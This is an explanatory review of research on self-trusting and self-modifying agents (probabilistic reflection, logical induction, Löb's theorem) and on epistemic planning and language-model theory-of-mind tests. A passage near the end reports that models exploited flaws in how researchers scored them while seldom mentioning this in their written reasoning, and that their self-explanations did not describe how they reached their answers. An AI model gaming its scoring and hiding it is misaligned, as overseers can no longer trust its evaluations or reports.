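Other researchers gave up certainty. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász did so in a 2013 draft, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. Their agent assigns each sentence φ a probability P(φ) and can also talk about its own probabilities. They asked for the following reflection principle:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P⟨φ⟩ < b) = 1.

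The agent is certain of its own probabilities to any desired accuracy, but need not know them exactly. For example, a sentence μ can be equivalent to "P⟨μ⟩ < ½". If the agent gave μ a probability of 0.4, it would be certain that this was below ½, and so certain of μ, which would make the probability 1 rather than 0.4. If it gave μ 0.6, it would be certain that μ was false, which would make the probability 0 rather than 0.6. A probability of exactly ½ causes no contradiction, because the agent knows that the value lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and within any narrower range around ½, but is unsure whether it is below ½.

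The four proved that such an assignment of probabilities exists, but their proof gives no way to compute it. An agent that can describe its own probabilities this well may still lack good reason to trust a successor. Soares and Fallenstein reported in 2014 that many of the Gödelian obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics "in a straightforward way".

Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, apply a similar idea to programs. An agent that predicts another by simulating it never finishes if the other is simulating it in turn. Instead, it can give a reflective oracle a description of the other program and ask whether the probability of a given output is above, say, ½. If the answer is yes, it asks about ¾, and so on, halving the range each time. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly the number in the question,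 in which case it may answer at random.

That exception handles a program that asks the oracle which of the program's two possible outputs is more likely, then produces the other. The oracle gives each answer with equal probability, so the program produces each output half the time and neither answer is wrong.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) applies these oracles to a game theory problem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. Each player in a long game chooses the best response to its beliefs about how the others play. To learn, each must give some probability to the strategies the others actually use. But the others are also choosing best responses, so the set of strategies the players consider has to include the best responses to beliefs about that same set. For decades researchers found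 only small sets with this property, and several proofs showed that particular versions of the problem have no solution.

Wyeth and colleagues construct a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to any reasonable beliefs about the set. When the players know the game and it repeats indefinitely, they approach an equilibrium in which nobody could gain more than a small amount by switching strategy. A similar result holds when they don't know which game they are in, if they act on hypotheses drawn at random according to their current probabilities. An earlier version of the paper, from 2016, covered unknown games but did not fully state or prove the solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem.

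These players all use the same oracle, and each can reason about others as capable as itself, so they do not need a chain of levels. However, their strategies are only limit-computable. A program can produce better and better approximations that eventually settle on the right answer, but it can't compute how close it is at any given moment. The players also learn to predict one another and respond well, which is different from proving in advance that a successor is safe.

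Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, is about an agent's trust in its own future beliefs. Their algorithm treats probabilities as prices in a market where a share in a sentence pays out 1 if the sentence is true. It sets the prices so that no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the algorithm kept missing a pattern in mathematics that an efficient program could detect, a trader could exploit the mistake indefinitely.

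One such pattern is that the algorithm's later prices are better than its earlier ones. So it comes to give a sentence a probability of roughly 90 per cent or more now, conditional on its later giving that sentence at least 90 per cent. It also becomes almost certain that its axioms produce no contradiction in proofs up to any computable length, though it never becomes certain that they produce none at all. This is close to the trust that Löb's theorem rules out for a prover. But it holds only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that takes, and an agent about to make an irreversible change to its own code needs assurance at that moment. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

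### Do real systems face the obstacle?

People predict their own behaviour and rely on their own judgement without proving anything, so a machine might do the same. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued for statistical guarantees over formal ones in an October 2013 conversation with Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Holden Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published the transcript as *A conversation about MIRI strategy*. Steinhardt doubted that reflection was generally recognised as an important problem in AI. Amodei said everyone agreed that a general AI would be far more complicated than a Mars rover, but they disagreed about whether to respond "by trying harder to get formal proofs and guarantees" or by thinking in more statistical terms.

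Yudkowsky said he would trust a statistical guarantee if the system being tested stayed the same. After a thousand successful draws from a barrel whose contents don't change, he would rely on the next draw. But an AI that becomes much more capable, or changes its own code, is no longer the system that passed the tests. He also worried that errors would accumulate. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the agent's goals, the chance of getting through a million rewrites unharmed is only about 37 per cent. He wanted something like a proof when the system modifies itself, and was content with probabilities elsewhere. He agreed that first-order logic was a poor way to describe the outside world, and wanted proofs about the agent's reasoning instead.

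Steinhardt replied that a system which failed whenever its circumstances changed would never become very capable. Brains make few decisions in any single place and keep working after losing a part. Yudkowsky answered that people cannot edit their own code, and that mistaken goals are harder to detect than mistaken beliefs. An agent with false beliefs makes predictions that fail, but if a tenth of its goals change, it may never observe anything that reveals the error. This is a good reason to protect an agent's goals with special care, but it does not show that formal proof is the only way to do so. The 37 per cent figure also assumes that nobody can detect and reverse a bad rewrite.

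Engineers also prove useful facts about software every day, although no algorithm can settle every question about every program. They do this by writing programs that are easy to analyse. That approach does not remove the obstacle, which arises even when the successor is an exact copy of the agent, because the missing step is from "we can prove this" to "this is true".

Löb's theorem still matters when computing power is limited. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version for agents that can search only for proofs up to a certain length. This version can help agents cooperate. Suppose two programs play the prisoner's dilemma once, each can read the other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Both cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. If there were a proof that both cooperate,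 each program would find it and cooperate. The programs can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem they can prove that both cooperate.

Soares and Fallenstein accepted that practical agents would mostly reason under uncertainty. But they expected an agent to want something close to formal verification before a dangerous self-modification, just as people want it for autopilot software, and they thought logic was a good place to start. Researchers were still working on tiling agents when *Seeking Collaborators* appeared. A commenter there thought the obstacle mattered for AI that improves itself to superintelligence, but preferred research on systems in which the top level of the learning algorithm stays fixed.

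In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that programs able to modify themselves should attach a proof to each modification. She thinks progress in verification and large language models has made this worth trying. If the program that checks the proofs never changes, people can vouch for it from outside, and the system does not have to prove its own reasoning sound. The obstacle returns if the system tries to replace the checker with an equally strong one.

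## What Bolander expected of socially intelligent machines, and what followed

When Muehlhauser asked whether industry or government already used introspective agents, Bolander said that, as far as he knew, the work was still theoretical. But he said applied researchers had begun to take an interest, and that Bernhard Nebel, a prominent figure in automated planning and robotics, had called epistemic planning the "next big thing". An ordinary planner searches for actions that bring about a physical state. In epistemic planning, goals and actions also concern what agents know, so the goal might be that a nurse knows where the medicine is. Bolander attributed the interest to robots, which have to act in surroundings they only partly know and among other agents.

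Most of Bolander's examples were machines that still needed social intelligence. The TUG hospital robot was well known for lacking it. Phone assistants such as Siri would need it, and so would earthquake rescue robots working in teams with people. The closest to a success was a robot bartender by Ron Petrick and co-authors, whose paper on it had won a best paper award in 2013 at ICAPS, the main planning conference. The robot used a first-order logic with knowledge as an operator, but its designers had restricted the logic in many ways to make it fast enough. Bolander thought the full logics were still too expressive to compute with. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to oneself and others. He guessed that hospital robots with any kind of general theory of mind might be 20 to 50 years away, which would be between 2034 and 2064.

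### How he chose problems

Bolander started with examples of sentences or lines of reasoning that he wanted a logic to express, and others that he wanted to exclude because they lead to contradictions or undecidability. He then defined the language, gave rules for reasoning in it, tested it on the examples, worked out how hard the reasoning is for a computer, and wrote a program. In 2014 his examples came from psychology. He wanted a logic that could "robustly deal with" every false-belief task that psychologists give people, and with a suitably general extension of that set.

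Other researchers started by building robots, some of which passed false-belief tasks about one person's belief. Bolander saw no clear way to extend their designs to beliefs about beliefs. He thought people who build before they understand the concepts tend to get ad hoc solutions.

Bolander's example of the slower route was description logic, a family of logics for reasoning about terms and their definitions. Work on it began in the early 1980s, and programs that could handle large databases, including medical ones, appeared in the early 2000s. He found it surprising that they worked so well, because their running time grows doubly exponentially in the worst case. He concluded that it is dangerous to dismiss an idea because it has only worked on toy examples, and equally dangerous for theorists to think that scale is not their concern. Description logic is one successful case, so it doesn't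 show how often theories get that far. Bolander acknowledged that his own line of work might never have any practical impact.

### A false-belief task in dynamic epistemic logic

Dynamic epistemic logic can represent the false-belief task with Anna's toy, which someone moves while the child is watching and Anna is out of the room. At first there is a single possible world, w, in which the toy is in the basket, and everyone knows this. The move then involves two events:

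- e₁: the toy goes from the basket to the box. This is what actually happens, and the child sees it.
- e₂: nothing happens. This is what Anna assumes, and she assumes that the child does too.

The new state consists of pairs, each combining an old world with an event that could happen in it. The pair (w, e₁) is the actual world, with the toy in the box, and in (w, e₂) the toy is still in the basket. An agent considers a pair possible if it considered both the old world and the event possible. So in the actual world the child considers only (w, e₁) possible and Anna considers only (w, e₂) possible. In (w, e₂), both consider only (w, e₂) possible.

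An agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds it considers possible. The child believes the toy is in the box, and Anna believes it is in the basket. The child also believes that Anna believes it is in the basket, and so predicts that she will look there. Principle A1, that whatever an agent knows is true, no longer holds for Anna, so the operator now stands for belief rather than knowledge.

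The same method covers harder tasks, such as one in which Anna secretly watches the move through a window. This task needs a third event, e₀, in which the toy moves and Anna sees it, but the child thinks that e₁ is happening. Anna then knows where the toy is and that the child expects her to look in the wrong place. Bolander found this kind of extension lacking in the robots of 2014.

The simple version fails when Anna comes back and looks in the box. Seeing the toy there rules out (w, e₂), the only world she considered possible. With no possible worlds left, she counts as believing everything, including that the toy is both in the box and not in it. Plausibility models avoid this by ranking worlds, so that an agent can fall back on one it had thought unlikely. Bolander's *Research publications* lists a 2026 paper with Hermine Grosinger that uses such models for agents that help others proactively.

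### Planning around what others know

A planner for this logic takes a starting state, a set of actions and a goal such as "Anna knows where her toy is", and has to find a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. Bolander and Mikkel Birkegaard Andersen proved in 2011 that no program can decide for every such problem whether a plan exists. Guillaume Aucher and Bolander showed in 2013 that this remains true even if actions can change only beliefs, not physical facts. The difficulty arises because agents may have to reason about beliefs about beliefs, to any depth.

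These results weaken Bolander's argument that modal logic often takes less computation. Planning with propositional modal logic is undecidable unless one restricts the actions or the agent, even though the logic itself is decidable.

Bolander, Burigana and Montali (2024), in *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning*, restrict the agent. Their planner may reason only to a depth b, where "Anna believes p" has depth 1 and "the child believes that Anna believes p" has depth 2. It works as follows:

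1. Set b to the depth of the goal.
2. Replace the starting state with the smallest one that agrees with it on every sentence up to depth b.
3. Try each available action and shrink the resulting state in the same way. If shrinking has lost information, subtract the depth of the action's own conditions and effects from the depth to which the state can be trusted.
4. Give up on a line of actions once its state is no longer reliable enough to check the goal.
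5. If no plan turns up, raise b by one and start again.

Any plan the program finds is correct, even for agents who reason to unlimited depth. If a plan exists, the program will eventually find it. For a plan of four actions, each of depth 1, and a goal of depth 2, a bound of b = 6 is always enough. If no plan exists, the program may keep raising b forever, as one would expect for an undecidable problem.

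Planning at greater depth takes far more computation. With two agents and two basic facts, the planner can tell apart at most 4 situations at depth 0, at most 1,024 at depth 1, and at most 2²⁰⁵⁰, a number with 618 digits, at depth 2. The method is therefore useful mainly when a shallow plan exists.

The 2024 experiments include a problem designed to show this. One agent must turn on several switches, each watched by a different supervisor, while the other agents believe that nothing has happened. With eight switches, the new planner took 16 seconds and an ordinary breadth-first search took 5 minutes. With nine, the new planner took 3 minutes, and the ordinary search was still running when it reached the researchers' 30-minute limit. The new planner was faster because the goal is only that the switches are on, so it could ignore everyone's beliefs. Even so, going from eight switches to nine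 made it about eleven times slower.

Bolander, Burigana and Montali (2025) published a version under the same title, in which they introduce a planner called DAEDALUS and report that it outperforms the established planner EFP 2.0 on several benchmarks. In *Epistemic Planning*, Burigana (2025) reports that the method ran out of time on 44 problems across nine families of puzzles, while breadth-first search ran out of time on 104. On six of the families, it failed to finish 31 problems and EFP 2.0 failed to finish 125. The results depended heavily on how the planner shrinks states. With an earlier technique, which made it harder to recognise states the planner had already visited, it ran out of time on 170 problems, more than breadth-first search did.

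These are still toy examples, such as passing on gossip or finding out what is in a box, but the field has grown. Nebel and Bolander were among the editors of a 2023 special issue on epistemic planning in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. The first International Epistemic Planning Competition was held at ICAPS in Dublin in 2026, as a new track of a planning competition that dates from 1998. Nebel's "next big thing" is now an established branch of planning research, but it is not yet a common way to control robots.

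Quantifying over beliefs has made less progress. In the framework Burigana describes, goals are still sentences of propositional modal logic. Bolander had recommended two books to Muehlhauser for first-order work. One of them, by Hector Levesque and Gerhard Lakemeyer, adds knowledge to the situation calculus, a first-order language for actions. Feng and Lakemeyer (2026), in *Decidable Multi-agent Epistemic Planning*, also use the situation calculus, and they too make planning decidable by limiting how deeply agents reason about one another. But a first-order language does not automatically provide what Bolander wanted in his thesis. Its variables usually stand for things such as blocks or people, whereas "Bill knows everything Sue knows" needs a variable for what is known.

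### Language models

In his 2014 answers, Bolander does not consider that a machine might pick up something like theory of mind from large amounts of text. Large language models do well on many of the tests he used as examples. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Michal Kosinski in which a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new false-belief tasks, so that a model could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do.

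Tomer Ullman had objected in 2023 that small changes to such tasks were enough to make a model fail. In one familiar task, someone who can't see inside a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often passed the original tasks but answered as if the person still held the false belief after changes like this one had removed it.

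de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, repeated both kinds of test on models from 2025, most of them trained to reason at length before answering. They wrote new altered stories in case the models had seen Ullman's. An answer earned full marks only if the reasoning was right too. The table gives average scores from 0 to 1. The second-order tasks ask what one character thinks another believes, and the last two columns average the published scores for the altered stories.

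| Model | First-order tasks | Second-order tasks | Altered stories that require picturing the scene | Other altered stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Grok-3-mini | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

In one of the stories that every model got wrong, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves it to a suitcase and leaves as well. When Adu comes back, the flower is presumably in plain view, so there is no false belief to work out. The models treated the flower as hidden, so they misjudged what Adu could see. In dynamic epistemic logic, a person makes that judgment when writing down the events, and the program only works out the consequences.

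The near-perfect scores on standard tasks should be read with caution, because there were only three stories of each kind and they closely resembled the best-known false-belief test. Some models' reasoning even identified the story as a classic example. De Haan and colleagues do not think recognition explains everything, since the models also improved on other kinds of test, but they attribute the improvement to finding the right answer more reliably rather than to a new kind of reasoning about minds. Claude's results fit this explanation. Reasoning did not raise its score on the standard stories, where it already had full marks, but raised it a good deal on most of the altered ones. Stronger models had replaced all of these by December 2026, so the zeros are results for 2025 models and do not show a lasting limit.

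Extra levels of reasoning about other minds did not make questions harder for the models in the way they do for people. Another test used stories about what one character thinks a second wants a third to do, with questions that went up to five levels. All the models answered every question at levels four and five correctly. Four of the five made mistakes at level three, all on the same questions, which may have been harder. The test is too small to show that the models have no limit, but it showed no sign of the fixed limit that Bolander expected to imitate. His logic has also been applied to such models. According to de Haan and colleagues, a method called DEL-ToM uses dynamic epistemic logic to guide extra computation while a model answers.

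### Can the models report on themselves?

Introspection, where Bolander started, is harder to test than reasoning about others. A language model will explain its answers if asked, but the explanation need not describe how it reached them. In an example from De Haan and colleagues, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". Claude, without reasoning, answered that Jake would believe the box contained shoes, because the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked why, it switched its answer to toys and gave good reasons, so this second explanation could not have described how it reached the first answer.

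The reasoning a model writes before it answers is also an incomplete record. De Haan and colleagues cite experiments in which models exploited flaws in how researchers scored them, but seldom mentioned this in their written reasoning when they could do it without writing any. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) reports that a behavioural test found specific weaknesses in how language models represent their own mental states. So these systems can talk fluently about themselves without the reliable access to their own knowledge that Bolander wanted for the robot with the striped block.

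### From stories to hospital wards

A hospital robot has to work out from its sensors who left the room and what moved while they were away, which a written story would state outright. It then has to decide what to do and act without getting in anyone's way. Bolander's group has worked on parts of this problem. His 2020 paper with Lasse Dissing implements theory of mind on a robot using dynamic epistemic logic, and his 2021 paper with Dissing and Nicolai Herrmann covers planning for robots that collaborate with people. The 2021 planner chooses an action for each state that may arise, and according to Burigana it improved on an earlier one in which each agent works out its own plan. Another 2021 paper combines planning with symbols that a program learns from the pixels of Atari games, so Bolander has not relied only on hand-written descriptions. He was still working on cooperation between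 agents in 2026, when Hu (2026), in *PR-BGI Workshop at ICAPS 2026*, announced his invited talk on "Implicitly Coordinating Agents".

Bolander was right that the work was at an early stage in 2014 and that the full logics had to be made more manageable before anyone could use them. His estimate for hospital robots can't be judged yet, because the earliest date he gave is eight years away and success on written stories is not enough to confirm it. He defined success as robust performance on a general extension of the standard tasks, and the models of 2025 had not quite achieved that even in text.

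His reason for expecting a long wait has held up less well. He thought researchers would have to understand theory of mind, then formalise it, then reduce the computation before they could build something useful. Language models reached high scores on the standard tasks before anyone had completed the first two steps. If robots can learn to judge who has seen what in a similar way, hospitals may not have to wait for a formal theory. They would still need assurance that the robot will not treat a flower in plain view as hidden, which a high average score on familiar stories does not provide.
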